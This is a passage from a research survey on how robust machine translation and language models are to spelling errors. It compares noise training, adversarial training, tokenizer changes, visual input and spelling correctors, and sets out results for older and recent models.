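In French, meanChar scored 34.3 BLEU on both clean and scrambled text. The ordinary charCNN scored 42.5 on clean text and 1.7 on fully scrambled text. Part of meanChar's eight-point loss on clean text may come from real anagrams, since "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel) are the same word to this model. Averaging does not help when a letter is wrong, and under keyboard typos meanChar scored 4.3, about half of charCNN's 8.3. In Czech, meanChar scored only 3.7 even on clean text, possibly because Czech words have so many forms.

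### Training on noisy text

Next, Belinkov and Bisk replaced charCNN's training text with a noisy copy and left the English translations unchanged, so that the model would learn to produce correct translations from misspelled sentences. When they combined several noises, a program picked one at random for each sentence. These are the French results:

| Noise in training | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural |
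|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Fully random | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Random and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model handled the kind of noise it was trained on, but little else. Training on full scrambling also helped with swaps, a mild form of scrambling, but not with keyboard typos. Training on a combination of random and keyboard noise raised the score on natural errors by just over a point. Only training on natural errors raised it much.

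The model trained on all three kinds of noise partly translated the scrambled Cambridge sentence. The start of its translation, about a study from Cambridge University, was correct, but the next part read "it doesn't matter which technology in a word".

The weights in charCNN's filters help explain how one network could handle such different kinds of damage. After training on scrambled words, each filter gave its six letter positions nearly equal weights, so it had learned to average letters much as meanChar does. After training on keyboard or natural errors, the weights varied widely between positions. In the model trained on the mixture, the variation fell in between, which suggests that it used some filters for averaging and others for specific patterns.

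The score of 36.0 on natural errors is less impressive than it looks because the misspellings for training and testing came from the same list. The list had an average of only 2.7 entries per French word, so most test misspellings had already appeared in training. The model could have learned them as extra vocabulary without becoming more tolerant of new ones. The list may also explain the low score on clean text. Every word with an entry was misspelled in the noisy copy, so the correct spellings of those words rarely appeared in training.

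### When synthetic noise did help

Collecting real misspellings for every language takes a lot of work, so it matters whether random errors can stand in for them. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found that they can, at least partly. They trained a Transformer that builds word vectors from letters, again on TED talks. For each word, their program did one of the following:

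- left it alone, with a probability of 60%;
- deleted a letter, as in "whle" for "whale" (10%);
- inserted one, as in "wxhale" (10%);
- replaced one, as in "whalz" (10%);
- swapped two neighbours, as in "wahle" (10%).

They tested the model on natural errors from the same sources that Belinkov and Bisk had used, none of which appeared in training. These are the results for German:

| Words with natural errors | Clean training | Noisy training |
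|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, noisy training recovered half of the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed the score on clean text by less than one point in all three languages. When 2.4% of words were misspelled, which is closer to ordinary writing, it raised the score by only 0.2 points.

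Karpukhin and colleagues then tested each type of noise separately on the German text with the most errors. Deletions alone raised the score from 12.5 to 17.4, insertions to 15.0 and swaps to 14.0, while replacements slightly lowered it. Removing deletions from the full mixture cut the score from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between the remaining letters, which forces the filters to tolerate letters in unexpected positions.

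Belinkov and Bisk had used neither of these, although about a third of the German errors they examined were missing letters. Their training on random and keyboard noise gained 1.6 points on natural errors in German, and Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture gained 2.5 when deletions were left out. On this evidence, the two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions.

The kind of noise may be only part of the explanation, however. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model on random replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps, in proportions they had measured in natural errors. Its German score on natural errors rose only from 17.2 to 20.2, about a fifth of the points lost to those errors, and its score on clean text fell from 31.8 to 28.3. They appear to have altered nearly every word. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and generated new errors each time a sentence came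 up in training, whereas Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed noisy copy. Keeping the noise moderate and constantly changing it may therefore matter as much as choosing its type. The studies also used different architectures, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

Karpukhin and colleagues' recipe did not consistently improve translation of Reddit posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Many of the unusual spellings in these posts are deliberate abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which are several edits away from the standard form.

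### Does the benefit spread to other languages?

Training a multilingual model on noise in one language might also help it handle noise in the others. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023) tested this in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* by adding noise to only the French training sentences of models that translate into English. They then damaged letters in 10% of the words in each test set. The last three rows come from a second model, which combined French with less closely related languages.

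| Source language | Clean text, ordinary training | Noisy text, ordinary training | Noisy text, French noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9 | 24.2 | 37.9 |
| German | 36.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Japanese | 16.8 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Chinese | 21.1 | 20.3 | 21.0 |

French recovered about three quarters of its loss, and German, Spanish and Italian recovered a fifth to a quarter of theirs. Arabic recovered a similar share even though it has a different alphabet, so shared spelling patterns can't be the only reason. The Chinese result means little, because the noise barely lowered the model's score and its score on clean Chinese also rose by half a point.

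The benefit was larger when the source language stayed the same. In a model translating from English, adding noise to only the English–French training pairs recovered nearly half of the loss for English to German. This is unsurprising, since the same encoder processes the English text in both cases.

Pan and colleagues also found that training on one kind of noise helped somewhat with another. Training on damaged letters raised the French score from 27.1 to 29.8 on text with whole words dropped, inserted, moved or replaced. Training on those word-level errors raised the score from 24.2 to 28.1 on text with damaged letters. These gains are much smaller than those from training on the matching noise, so a developer who knows which errors to expect should still train on them.

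### Training against chosen edits

Training on random noise gave little protection against an attacker. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a French model on all three of Belinkov and Bisk's noises, it scored 30.7 BLEU on natural errors but only 7.1 when an attacker used gradients to choose the edits. A model without the noise training scored 5.4 on the same kind of attack.

In adversarial training, the program attacks the model while it is still learning. For each batch of sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues used the model's current gradients to find a damaging edit for every word. They then trained it on both the clean and the edited sentences, with the correct translation as the target for each. They used their fast one-shot attack, and training took about three times as long as usual. Here are the French results:

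| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Chosen edits, scrambling and natural errors | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

Training on adversarially chosen edits raised the score under attack from 5.4 to 31.9 and barely lowered the score on clean text. It also protected against random edits as well as training on random edits did, whereas training on random edits gave much weaker protection against chosen ones. The model still scored only 7.8 on fully scrambled words, which no single edit resembles, until the researchers added scrambled words to the training text.

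The test used the same one-shot attack as the training. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test the defended model against their slower searches or their attacks that remove or replace a particular word. The score of 31.9 therefore shows only that the model resists one kind of attack, and a slower search could probably do more damage.

The edits used for training also need to preserve the meaning. If a program replaces "Pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building) and keeps the old translation as the target, it teaches the model to mistranslate. Michel and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit by training a word-based recurrent model to minimise

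loss = (1 − α) × loss on the original sentence + α × loss on the edited sentence

With α = 1, the model sees only edited sentences. The last column gives the relative fall in chrF under a character-swap attack:

| Training, French to English | Clean BLEU | Score lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.3 | 23.6% |
| Unconstrained word replacements | 34.0 | 25.7% |
| Character swaps | 35.3 | 15.7% |

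When the original sentences had half the weight (α = 0.5), unconstrained replacements no longer lowered the clean score, but they still didn't make the model more robust. Character swaps cut the loss to 16.1% at this setting.

This comparison favours character swaps, because the test used the same kind of edit. The result may also depend on the word-based vocabulary. Every swapped word became the same unknown symbol, so the model may mainly have learned to translate sentences with missing words. A subword model would have a harder task, because each misspelling splits into different pieces.

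### Damaging the decoder's input too

A misspelling in the source can make the decoder output a wrong word, which can then cause an error in the next word. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) train the model to handle both problems by replacing words in the source sentence and in the target words fed to the decoder.

On the source side, they choose a quarter of the positions at random in most of their experiments. A language model proposes ten words that would fit each position, which keeps the sentence plausible. Let e(w) be the vector for candidate w, e(x) the vector for the current word, and g the gradient of the translation loss with respect to that vector. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of

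cos( e(w) − e(x), g )

The program picks the candidate that moves the vector most nearly in the direction g, which raises the loss. If g is (1, 0) and two candidates would move the vector by (2, 1) and (1, 3), their cosines with g are 0.89 and 0.32, so the program picks the first.

It then alters the words the decoder receives as its own earlier output in the same way. It is more likely to alter words at positions where the decoder attends to the altered source words, since mistakes are most likely there. The decoder must still predict the correct next word, so it is trained to continue after an error.

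For Chinese to English, the score on clean text rose from 44.6 to 47.0 BLEU. When a program replaced 15% of the source words with similar ones, the score rose from 35.7 to 39.9. More than half of this 4.2-point gain reflects better translation in general, because the score on clean text also rose by 2.4 points. The loss from noise fell only from 8.9 points to 7.1. The program substituted different words instead of misspelling the original ones, so some replacements may have changed the meaning.

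Altering only the decoder's input raised the score on clean text to 46.3, compared with 45.2 for altering only the source. Training the model to recover from mistakes in the decoder's input was apparently more useful than altering the source, at least on clean text. The whole procedure added at most 20% to the training time.

### Changing how the model takes in text

A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, so a model may get little training on the pieces that a misspelled word splits into. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) varies the splits during training. Each time byte pair encoding could merge two pieces, it skips the merge with a probability of 10%. "Unrelated" is usually one token, but during training it may appear as "un" + "relat" + "ed", or as "u" + "n" + "relate" + "d". After training, the tokenizer uses its normal splits again.

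The model therefore learns what the pieces of common words mean. The vector for "comptroll" was closest to those of unrelated fragments such as "yugosl" after ordinary training, but closest to those of "comptroller", "controlled" and similar words after training with BPE-dropout.

On German text with 10% of the words misspelled, the score rose from 29.7 to 32.0 BLEU, while on clean text it rose from 32.7 to 34.2. Across four models, the method reduced the drop in score caused by misspellings by 28% to 44%, although no misspellings appeared in training. Translation took about the same time as before. Training requires more computation because sentences become about a quarter longer and the model generally needs more steps.

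A more radical option is to represent the source text without tokens. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, draw each sentence as a greyscale image and cut it into narrow, overlapping slices. A small network turns each slice into a vector, and the vectors go into an otherwise ordinary Transformer. Changing a letter affects only the few slices that contain it. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look almost the same in the image, so substituting look-alike characters has much less effect.

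The visual model scored 25.9 BLEU on German with the letters rearranged, and a subword model scored 1.9. One French example replaced letters with similar-looking digits, so "70 ans" (70 years) became "70 an5" and "une" (a) became "un3". The subword model's translation described a 75-year-old man who wants "a third new hip", while the visual model's correctly described a 70-year-old who would like a new hip.

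Results on clean text were mixed. With about 200,000 training sentences, the visual model beat the subword model in German, by 35.1 to 33.6, but scored up to 1.3 points lower in the six other languages. With millions of sentences, it was a point behind in German and a point ahead in Chinese. Salesky and colleagues found that training took about twice as long at the slice spacing that usually worked best. This is a better trade-off than converting the image back into characters, as the defence against invisible characters did, because there is no recognition step to introduce spelling mistakes.

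### Correcting the source first

A spelling corrector works with any translation system, including one whose owner keeps the model private. Google's spell checker had recovered only part of the loss in Belinkov and Bisk's test, and none in Czech. Peters and Martins tried two newer correctors on English text. JamSpell is a conventional program that considers three words at a time and processes over 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other is a version of mT5 with 1.2 billion parameters, which they trained to correct errors using the whole sentence. This table shows how closely the text matched the original, measured by chrF, after a program had damaged every word:

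| Damage | Uncorrected | After JamSpell | After mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Dropped letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Keyboard typo | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |
| Swapped letters | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |

The benefit of spelling correction depended on the translation model. When at least half of the words were damaged, correction with mT5 raised the COMET score of a small English-to-French OPUS model by more than 40 points. The gains were smaller for NLLB-200 and TowerInstruct, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. On clean text, JamSpell never lowered the score by more than half a point, and mT5 never lowered it by more than 0.11.

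These tests suited mT5 because Peters and Martins had chosen among its training versions by their performance on similar artificial errors. On English Reddit posts, where only about 2% of words are misspelled, both correctors lowered the scores of all four translation models by at least one point. With TowerInstruct, mT5 improved the translations of 29% of the posts and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%. When nearly all the words are already right, a corrector has many chances to replace an unusual word that the writer meant.

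Picking the best of three versions of each post, the uncorrected one and two corrected ones, would have added about one point, but this requires a reference translation. Further training on translated Reddit posts, which teaches slang and style as well as spelling, added more, with gains of 1.9 points for the OPUS model and 1.7 for NLLB-200.

### What is worth its cost for a strong model?

These defences recovered the most performance when the untreated model failed badly. A strong model has less to recover, and most of the defences require special training, which Peters and Martins point out takes more computation as models grow. They also note that a new architecture can't be added to a finished model. The visual method needs a new architecture, so it can't be used with existing language models. BPE-dropout keeps the usual vocabulary, so a developer could apply it during further training,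 but Provilkov and colleagues tested it only on models trained from scratch.

Further training on noisy examples does not always require a lot of hardware. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) describes training language models on sentences supplied with misleading reference material and paired with correct translations, so that the models learn to ignore the material. The method adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so it needs just one GPU. The same approach could work with misspelled sentences, but the experiment used false information rather than typos.

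Ordinary training may already provide much of the benefit. Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, trained a seven-billion-parameter translation model on 135,000 instructions, mostly for translation and related tasks. They tested it on English-to-Spanish translation with swapped, doubled or deleted letters. At the highest noise level, the relative loss in BLEU was 18 to 21 percentage points smaller than before this training. The training also improved translation of clean text, so the developers would have had good reason to do it anyway.

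For ordinary typos, a separate corrector is hard to justify if the model is at least as robust as GPT-3.5. It makes more sense for a small model that must run on little compute and receives badly misspelled text. Even then, the mT5 corrector has about five times as many parameters as the English-to-French model whose input it corrected, and the same compute might be better used to run a stronger translator. JamSpell avoids this problem because it is very fast.

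The model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's three kinds of noise handled all of them well but still performed very poorly on edits chosen to cause errors. A language model that copes with random typos may have the same weakness. Ebrahimi and colleagues' training method addresses this weakness directly, but they tested it only on small recurrent models. It also triples training time, which would be very expensive for a large language model. Rules that remove invisible characters cost almost nothing by comparison, and they work with a model of any size because they run before the tokenizer.

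## Did larger, pretrained models become robust to spelling errors?

Translation models of the 2020s handle random misspellings much better than the systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested in 2017. Misspellings still reduce translation quality somewhat, especially in languages with little training text. Larger models tend to do better, but size alone does not explain the improvement.

### Recent models

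Wali and Nisioi (2025), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, tested four systems on 997 sentences in Hausa, a West African language with about 80 million speakers. Their program imitated the errors in Hausa tweets. Most often it removed the space between two words, but it also replaced special Hausa letters with plain ones and dropped, doubled or swapped letters. These are the scores for translation into English, with MetricX rescaled so that higher is better:

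| System | BLEU, clean | BLEU, noisy | BLEU lost | MetricX, clean | MetricX, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3 | 24.5 | 27% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Google Translate | 42.0 | 33.1 | 21% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| NLLB-200 | 36.5 | 26.9 | 26% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Hunyuan | 13.6 | 7.9 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The noise was heavy. Another test set made with the same recipe would have needed about one word-level correction for every two words to restore the original text. A system that lost every damaged word and translated the others as before would keep only 18% of its BLEU score, according to the formula that fitted Belinkov and Bisk's results. GPT-5.1 and NLLB-200 kept almost three quarters of theirs, so they must have recovered most of the damaged words. In 2017, Nematus kept less than a third of its score when 38% of the words contained natural errors. The comparison is rough because a missing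 space damages two words but leaves every letter in place.

GPT-5.1 lost about the same share of its BLEU score as NLLB-200, a translation model from 2022, but lost less on MetricX. Hunyuan, a seven-billion-parameter translation model from Tencent, did worst. It had not learned Hausa, although it had recently led an international translation competition in 30 of 31 languages.

Some of the loss occurred because the spelling errors changed the meaning of the source text, rather than because the systems translated it badly. Joining "ba shi" into "bashi", for example, can turn a sentence about food that isn't delicious into one about delicious food bought on credit.

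Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with a program called MulTypo, which imitates the way people mistype. It uses the keyboard layout of each language, never changes the first letter of a word and leaves numbers alone. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its sentences to be natural, compared with about 5 for typos that ignored the keyboard. These are the translation scores of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

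| Words with errors | Random typos | MulTypo | Errors from Wikipedia's edit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| 40% | 30.2 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| 70% | 24.2 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

As the error rate rose from 10% to 70%, the score fell by 16% with MulTypo and by 32% with random typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos do less harm because similar ones occur in the training text. That doesn't explain why the real errors from Wikipedia did the most harm. The Wikipedia list also includes words replaced by others with different meanings, which may account for the difference.

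Spelling errors can still make newer models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed 10% of the words in questions about reading, common sense and arithmetic. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard typos and to 85.8% with swapped letters. When the model reasoned at length before answering, keyboard typos lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points instead of 9.3. These were not translation tasks, and Zhu and colleagues trace most of the arithmetic failures to numbers, where a typo that changed a digit also changed the correct answer.

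### Equal on clean text, far apart on misspelled text

Peters and Martins provide the most direct comparison between older and newer translation models. They used FLORES-200, a public collection of translated sentences, and altered between 10% and 100% of the words by swapping, dropping or doubling letters or by imitating keyboard typos. They tested translation between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions. They based the keyboard typos on a layout suited to each language, such as AZERTY for French and QWERTY for English and Portuguese. For Korean, they broke syllables down into keystrokes before adding errors.

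To summarise each set of results in one number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to the losses. Let p be the share of words altered and D(p) the fall in COMET from the clean score. The line must start at zero, since there is no loss without noise. Its slope is the COMET-slope:

COMET-slope = − Σ p × D(p) / Σ p²

The sums cover all the noise levels. A slope of −50 means that the line predicts a loss of 50 points when every word contains an error and 10 points when one word in five does. Here are the results for English to French with swapped letters:

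| Model | Parameters | Clean COMET | COMET-slope | Predicted loss at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.7 | −71.0 | 14.2 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | −21.8 | 4.4 |
| TowerInstruct | 7 billion | 88.8 | −18.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 88.8 | −4.5 | 0.9 |

The four models score within about one point of each other on clean text, so an ordinary test would show little difference between them. Misspellings lower OPUS's score about 16 times as much as GPT-3.5's.

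The predicted losses at 20% noise are less certain than the ranking. The formula weights each noise level p by p², so if the levels were 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, the lowest two together would carry only 1.3% of the total weight. A hypothetical model that loses 40p² points would lose 1.6 points at 20% noise, but its COMET-slope of −31.4 would predict a loss of 6.3. The slope therefore summarizes how a model handles heavy noise well, but it is unreliable for predicting the effect of occasional typos.

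Other errors and languages gave these slopes:

| Direction and noise | OPUS | NLLB | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, dropped letter | −64.3 | −21.6 | −18.6 | −7.3 |
| English to French, doubled letter | −47.4 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| English to French, keyboard typo | −73.4 | −25.1 | −27.1 | −8.2 |
| French to English, swap | −66.0 | −20.8 | −27.6 | −5.9 |
| Korean to English, swap | −50.0 | −22.9 | −26.2 | −20.9 |
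| Korean to English, doubled letter | −31.1 | −4.2 | −7.7 | −5.6 |

OPUS lost the most in all 32 combinations of translation direction and noise. GPT-3.5 usually lost the least, but its lead almost disappeared when the source was Korean, and with doubled letters in Korean it did slightly worse than NLLB.

TowerInstruct's robustness also depended on the source language. It handled swaps better in English than in French, German, Portuguese or Korean, perhaps because its base model, Llama 2, was trained mostly on English text. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models also withstood typos better when translating from English than into English.

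GPT-3.5's results may also overstate its robustness, because the FLORES test sentences are freely available online and could have been in its training data, which OpenAI has not published. A model that had seen a test sentence with its translation might recognise the sentence even when every word was misspelled.

NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English from misspelled French as the noise increased, as measured with the language model GPT-2. This fluency makes their remaining errors harder to notice.

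### Is size the reason?

The OPUS models are at least 14 times smaller than NLLB, so Peters and Martins tested whether size explained the difference in robustness by repeating the English-to-French swaps with models of other sizes. M2M-100 with 1.2 billion parameters degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while NLLB with 1.3 billion did about as well as the version with 3.3 billion. The smallest NLLB, with 600 million, fell in between.

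M2M-100 has about five times as many parameters as OPUS but is only slightly more robust, which is strong evidence that size alone does not explain robustness. M2M-100 also covers 100 languages, which suggests that multilingual training is not enough either.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of 41 models that sorted users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B, its successor with about the same number of parameters. The factor of nine may be imprecise because the test used 500 requests and a single random set of typos.

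Size does seem to help when the developers keep the rest of the recipe similar. Zhao and colleagues report how much of its score each model lost with typos in 10% of the words, averaged over translation and several other tasks:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | under 5% |
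| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The loss shrank steadily with model size in two families, but in Qwen3 the largest model lost the same share as the smallest. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text and found that the larger models in both families lost less accuracy under heavy noise. Their predicted probabilities did not show the same advantage, so a larger model may make fewer mistakes but still give poor estimates of how likely it is to be wrong.

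### Is the tokenizer the reason?

A misspelled word usually splits into more tokens than the correct one. Peters and Martins measured the average number of tokens per word, which researchers call fertility:

| Tokenizer | English, clean | English, keyboard typos | Korean, clean | Korean, keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 2.93 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.02 |
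| TowerInstruct | 1.42 | 2.47 | 6.37 | 7.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 4.17 | 5.12 |

In English, typos more than doubled the number of tokens for OPUS and increased it by 57% to 80% for the other three, which also makes translation slower. But GPT-3.5 lost far less quality than OPUS, even though its tokenizer breaks up misspelled English almost as badly as OPUS's.

Korean is a better test because the tokenizers differ more. TowerInstruct and GPT-3.5 split even correctly spelled Korean into very small pieces, so an error changes fewer of them. Peters and Martins compared the tokens of clean sentences with those of the same sentences with a swap in every word. On a scale where 100 means identical tokens, the overlap was 50 for TowerInstruct, 40 for GPT-3.5, 28 for NLLB and 22 for OPUS.

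A stable tokenizer may help, but it cannot account for the differences in robustness between these models. If overlap were the main cause, TowerInstruct should have been the most robust on Korean, but it lost 26.2 points under swaps, while NLLB lost 22.9. OPUS had almost as much overlap as NLLB but lost more than twice as many points.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, separated tokens from spelling altogether. They left school arithmetic problems correctly spelled but gave them to language models as one token per character. These are the percentages of correct answers:

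| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8 | 69.6 |

The largest Qwen3 model could handle text in which every word was broken up. Model size clearly mattered here, but so did model family, because Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters lost about as much performance as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

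Misleading tokens may do more harm than small ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered only 3.2% of the problems correctly. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours. Inserting two As after each character did less damage than inserting one, except when the researchers forced every character into its own token.

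Zhu and colleagues argue that language models fail on misspelled questions mainly because misspellings break up words, but their controlled experiment supports this only weakly. They gave Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters 500 arithmetic problems in several versions. It answered 69.4% correctly with clean text, 64.2% with keyboard typos and 66.2% with harmless extra words that made the problems as long as the typos did. It therefore solved only ten fewer problems with typos than with the extra words. With swapped letters, which broke up the words as much as the typos did, it scored 68.2%, higher than with the extra words.

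In a statistical analysis of 4,160 examples, the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer became wrong, which fits their account better. But a word that splits into strange pieces is often hard to recognise from its letters too, so the analysis can't fully separate the two causes.

### What models learn from ordinary training

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at different stages of its training. They gave it programming problems split into unusual tokens, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable", without changing any letters. They measured how far the model's internal vector for the end of the problem moved from its usual position.

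The average shift shrank during training in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The model had not been trained on alternative splits, as it would have been with BPE-dropout, so it acquired some of this tolerance from ordinary text. It also solved more of the oddly split problems as training went on, with a large improvement when its developers began teaching it to follow instructions.

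That last result does not clearly extend to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-trained models scored higher than their counterparts without instruction training, but typos often lowered their scores by at least as many points.

Training data is the best remaining explanation for the difference between M2M-100 and NLLB, but the evidence is indirect. Models tolerate errors best in languages with plenty of training text, and models of the same size but different generations can differ greatly in robustness. Karpukhin and colleagues showed that training small models on misspellings helps them tolerate other misspellings. Web text contains many misspellings, so a model trained on a lot of it learns from them even if nobody adds them deliberately.

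But NLLB and M2M-100 also differ in their tokenizers and training methods. To isolate the effect of the data, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on ordinary web text and once on the same text with its spelling corrected.

Robustness to spelling errors does not appear to require pretraining on plain text. NLLB, like OPUS, learned mainly from translated sentences, yet it closed about three quarters of the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 on English-to-French swaps. TowerInstruct, whose base model learned from plain text, did only slightly better than NLLB on that test and worse on several others.

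### How often does a small error ruin a translation?

Guerreiro and colleagues measured how often translations from English into 31 languages collapse completely, which average losses do not show. They misspelled words by changing each character with a probability of 1%, added a common token at the start of the sentence, or capitalised some words.

To count failures, Guerreiro and colleagues adapted the two thresholds that earlier researchers had used. They kept only sentences that every model translated acceptably, with a score above 9 on a version of BLEU designed for many languages, and then took the fifth of sentences with the best average scores. A model hallucinated if its translation of the altered sentence scored below 3. The numbers in brackets are approximate counts, calculated from the published rates on the assumption of about 1,200 altered sentences per language:

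| Model | Parameters | 7 low-resource languages | 19 mid-resource languages | 5 high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 small | 418 million | 0.26% (22) | 0.14% (32) | 0 |
| M2M-100 medium | 1.2 billion | 0.08% (7) | 0.04% (8) | 0 |
| M2M-100 large | 12 billion | 0.30% (25) | 0.02% (4) | 0 |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 0.21% (18) | 0.01% (2) | 0.02% (1) |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 0.06% (5) | 0.18% (42) | 0 |

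In mid-resource languages, which have a moderate amount of training data, failures became steadily rarer as M2M-100 grew. In low-resource languages, the largest model failed about as often as the smallest. This result rests on few cases, and the large model did especially badly in one language, Asturian. It is therefore weak evidence that larger models fail more often, but it does not support the idea that size solves the problem.

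The medium M2M-100 model almost never collapsed in Guerreiro and colleagues' test, although Peters and Martins found it nearly as fragile as OPUS. The tests measured different things. Guerreiro and colleagues used a 1% error rate per character, which puts a typo in only about 6% of six-letter words, and they counted only damage that pushed the score below 3. Peters and Martins altered up to 100% of words.

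They conclude that the quality of the original translation hardly predicts which sentences will fail, because the correlations were between −0.02 and −0.05. With such a rare event, however, a correlation is bound to be small. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a share p of cases, the correlation is

r = d × √(p(1 − p))

Here d is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average original scores of the sentences that failed and those that didn't. The small M2M-100 model failed about 54 times in 37,000, which makes the square root 0.038. A correlation of −0.05 therefore means that the sentences that later failed had originally scored about 1.3 standard deviations lower. This large gap may partly reflect the generally lower scores of low-resource languages.

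The results for SMaLL100 suggest that training and design can matter more than size. Its developers trained it to imitate the large M2M-100 model, which has 36 times as many parameters, using the same amount of data for each language pair where possible. SMaLL100 failed less often than M2M-100 in low- and mid-resource languages.

The difference was much larger on unaltered text. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested translation between English and low-resource languages, the small, medium and large M2M-100 models hallucinated on 15.2%, 12.5% and 11.2% of sentences, and SMaLL100 on 2.4%. They suggest that SMaLL100 benefited from balanced training data and from having 3 decoder layers instead of 12, which may force it to rely more on the encoder. Nobody tested these two changes separately. Although SMaLL100 hallucinated less, its translations were not better on average.

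GPT-3.5 failed in different ways from M2M-100, which often produced repetitive output. In one case, GPT-3.5 was asked to translate into Lithuanian an English sentence about sharks that contained the misspellings "humams" and "Mosb". It instead wrote the translation instruction in Lithuanian, then repeated the sentence in English with both misspellings corrected.

Another failure looked more like the older hallucinations. After someone added "or" to the start of a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin, GPT-3.5's Croatian output was about mysterious figures hiding behind the Spartacist League.

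### Does tolerance of typos protect against an attacker?

An attacker needs only one edit that works, so a model can become much more robust on average and remain almost as easy to attack. Suppose that a share q of the 2,500 possible one-letter replacements in a 100-letter sentence ruins the translation, and that each replacement has the same independent chance of doing so. The probability that the sentence contains at least one ruinous replacement is

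1 − (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁰

| Share of replacements that ruin the translation | Sentences with at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 22% |

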